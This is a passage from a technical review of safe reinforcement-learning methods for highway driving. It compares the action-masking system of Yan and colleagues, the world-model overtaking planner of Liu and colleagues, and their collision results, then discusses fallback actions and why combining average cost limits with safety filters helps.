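At every decision, the June 2026 system by Yan and colleagues checks the four gaps described earlier, ahead and behind in both lanes. It then uses a table to convert the results into a set of permitted actions.

| Gaps in the present lane | Both gaps in the next lane are safe | A gap in the next lane is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | faster, slower, hold speed, change lane | faster, slower, hold speed |
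| Only the gap behind too short | faster, hold speed, change lane | faster, hold speed |
| Only the gap ahead too short | slower, change lane | slower |
| Both too short | change lane | hold speed |

Eleven neural networks propose actions. One chooses among all four actions, four choose among three, and six choose between two. The network with all four actions makes the first proposal. If the table rejects "faster", for example, the network without "faster" proposes one of the other three actions. If the table rejects that proposal too, the network with only the two remaining actions proposes one of them. If the table rejects all three proposals, the car takes the one remaining action. Each network trains only on the decisions for which the system uses it.

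This design is meant to avoid abrupt switches between a learned policy and a rule-based emergency controller. But in the printed update, each network takes the highest value among all its own actions in the next state, including any the table would not permit there, a flaw that Constrained Q-learning removes.

Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on a two-lane road, an entry ramp and an exit ramp. In the harder versions, a nearby car may suddenly force its way into the ego vehicle's lane. The chance of this is 1 in 9 for an aggressive driver, 1 in 27 for a cautious one and zero for a normal one, and each car tries at most once. These are the shares of test drives without a collision:

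| Task | Ordinary Q-network | Lagrangian Q-network | One network with a safety check | Same, with lane mappings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
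| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, a single network with a safety check was almost as safe as the full system. With forced cut-ins on two lanes, most of the improvement came from the lane mappings. One mapping counts a car straddling the lane marking as being in both lanes, so the check reacts before the car has finished changing lanes. Adding the other networks and the reward machine raised the collision-free share from 87.5 to 92.9 per cent.

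The extra networks seem to have helped more with completing the task. In ordinary traffic, the full system took its exit in 80.2 per cent of drives, compared with 50.2 per cent for the single network with mappings. It still missed the exit in about one drive in five, which collision rates would not show.

The comparison with the Lagrangian method provides little evidence about average limits in general. That method crashed more often than the ordinary network in three of the six tasks and never took the exit in ordinary traffic. A constrained policy that is both less safe and less successful than an unconstrained one has probably not trained properly.

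On a three-lane road, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but crashed in 13.4 per cent of drives with forced cut-ins. Those crashes contradict Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their method stays collision-free during both training and deployment.

The result for ordinary traffic is also limited, because the test drives were short and slow. There were ten runs of 100 drives, each lasting at most 40 seconds at an average of 7.34 m/s. In total, the car covered about 180 miles, while US drivers average about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash. The car could go no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. At 30 m/s, the braking distance would be nine times as long as at 10 m/s.

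### Discarding predicted trajectories

The September 2026 overtaking planner by Liu and colleagues evaluates sequences of actions instead of single ones. It uses a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how traffic will develop and what reward and cost will follow. At each decision, the planner goes through these steps:

1. Three sources, which the study calls experts, propose sequences of accelerations and steering angles. One is a policy trained with a multiplier under an average cost limit. Another reuses the good solutions from the previous decision, and the last is a rule-based controller.
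2. The world model predicts what would follow from each sequence.
3. The planner discards every sequence whose expected discounted cost exceeds a risk budget.
4. It ranks the remaining sequences by reward and keeps the best.
5. The car carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

The planner summarises the surviving sequences as a mixture of several bell curves. A single curve could average "brake and stay" and "accelerate and move over" into accelerating with too little steering, which would take the car into the vehicle ahead. If the surviving sequences differ widely, the planner treats the situation as uncertain and draws more proposals from the rule-based controller.

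The risk budget limits the expected cost over the predicted outcomes. This is still a kind of average, but the planner recalculates it for the current situation at every decision, so low costs on an empty road can't offset a dangerous manoeuvre in traffic. A larger budget allows more danger. A collision adds 5 to the cost, so a budget of 6 could allow a sequence that is predicted to end in a crash.

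These are the shares of highway-env test drives without a collision:

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking planner | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| SafeDreamer (world model with cost constraints) | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Soft actor-critic with an average cost limit | 86.1% | 82.0% | 62.4% |
| Soft actor-critic without a limit | 89.0% | 81.0% | 58.0% |
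| Rule-based controller | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average cost limit alone made little difference to collisions. The planner did much better than either version of soft actor-critic, but the planner also had a world model and a rule-based controller. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule-based controller, the collision-free share in medium traffic fell from 97.8 to 85.4 per cent, while the average speed rose from 30.8 to 32.3 m/s. Without the solutions carried over from the previous decision, the collision-free share fell to 74.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without the risk budget, so the effect of discarding sequences is unknown.

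The rule-based controller is the safest method in the table, partly because it follows the same driver models as the surrounding traffic. Liu and colleagues don't report its reward, so a reader can't tell whether the planner's collisions came with a higher reward.

### Predictions and fallbacks

A rule applied at every decision keeps the car safe for a whole drive only if each action it permits leads to a state that again offers a safe action. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has been proved to meet this condition for one car following another, provided the car ahead never brakes harder than assumed. None of the four highway systems has such a proof for a car that also changes lanes. They rely on predictions of other drivers' actions and on a fallback that the designers assume is safe.

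Assuming that other drivers keep a constant speed gives good predictions for a very short time. If another driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the prediction is wrong by 1 metre after one second and by 25 metres after five. Looking further ahead therefore includes slowly developing dangers that a short look ahead misses, but predicts them badly.

Learned predictions have the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested predictions 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps ahead. Fifteen steps worked best, and at 20, accumulated prediction errors made the results unstable. At ten decisions per second, 15 steps last 1.5 seconds, less time than a lane change takes. A sequence can stay within the risk budget because the danger it creates comes after the prediction ends.

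In the SUMO study, the fallback is to stay in the lane, which Kalweit and colleagues define as always safe. This guarantees that the safe action set is never empty, but it doesn't make the action safe. For example, the ego vehicle may be travelling at 30 m/s when a car doing 22 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle's controller takes one second to react, the ego vehicle closes 8 metres before it brakes and would need another 5.3 metres to match the other car's speed at 6 m/s². The total of 13.3 metres exceeds the gap, so the cars collide. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle needs only 7.7 metres and avoids the collision. Whether staying in the lane is safe depends on the speed controller, which the learned policy doesn't control.

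The table that Yan and colleagues use has a weaker fallback, which is to hold speed when all the gaps are too short. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 6 metres behind a car doing 5 m/s, with another car close behind and no room in the next lane. If it holds its speed, it hits the car ahead in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes, the car behind might hit it, but that collision would probably be milder. The table still lists holding speed as safe because at least one action must always be allowed.

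The safe distances in that system may also be too short for human drivers. Yan and colleagues use the same symbol for the reaction time and the simulation step of 0.125 seconds. If the two values are equal, the safe distance at 10 m/s allows 1.25 metres for reacting, but a driver who takes one second to react would travel 10 metres in that time.

Designers could use more pessimistic predictions and require longer gaps, but a strict rule hinders progress more than an average limit does. In the dense traffic described earlier, no gap is long enough for a safe merge. An average limit would still permit an occasional merge, while a filter that requires the full safe distance would never permit one.

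### An average limit on top of a filter

An average limit is not a better guarantee, despite these weaknesses. A policy trained under one also depends on the simulated drivers, and it may drive dangerously on some trips even when it meets the limit. The limit also gives no protection during training. In all six tasks tested by Yan and colleagues, the share of training drives without a collision was 1.000 for the full system, compared with 0.06 to 0.90 for the Lagrangian method, although that method seems to have trained badly.

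An average limit can count what actually happens, including dangers the filter failed to predict, which is a good reason to use both. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 4 per cent of merges and the filter catches nine out of ten of these actions. The car then carries out a dangerous action in 0.4 per cent of merges. If training under an average limit reduces such proposals to 1 per cent of merges, and the filter still catches the same share, that figure falls to 0.1 per cent. In practice, the filter might catch a smaller share, because the policy would probably learn to avoid the obvious dangers first.

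The merging study and the overtaking planner both combine an average limit with a shield. When the shield replaces a command in the merging study, the program records only the cost of the replacement, so the policy never learns that its own proposal was dangerous. If the multiplier also falls, as described earlier, the policy can come to rely on the shield, which is a problem in any situation that the shield doesn't recognise. An engineer can correct this by adding a cost each time the shield intervenes, so that the average limit also restricts how often it does so.

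A filter works best for severe events that the car can predict reliably, such as hitting another car alongside it when changing lanes. If the filter also blocked every action that might make another driver brake, the car could hardly ever merge. An average limit is better for these milder, more common conflicts because it allows a few while keeping their number low.
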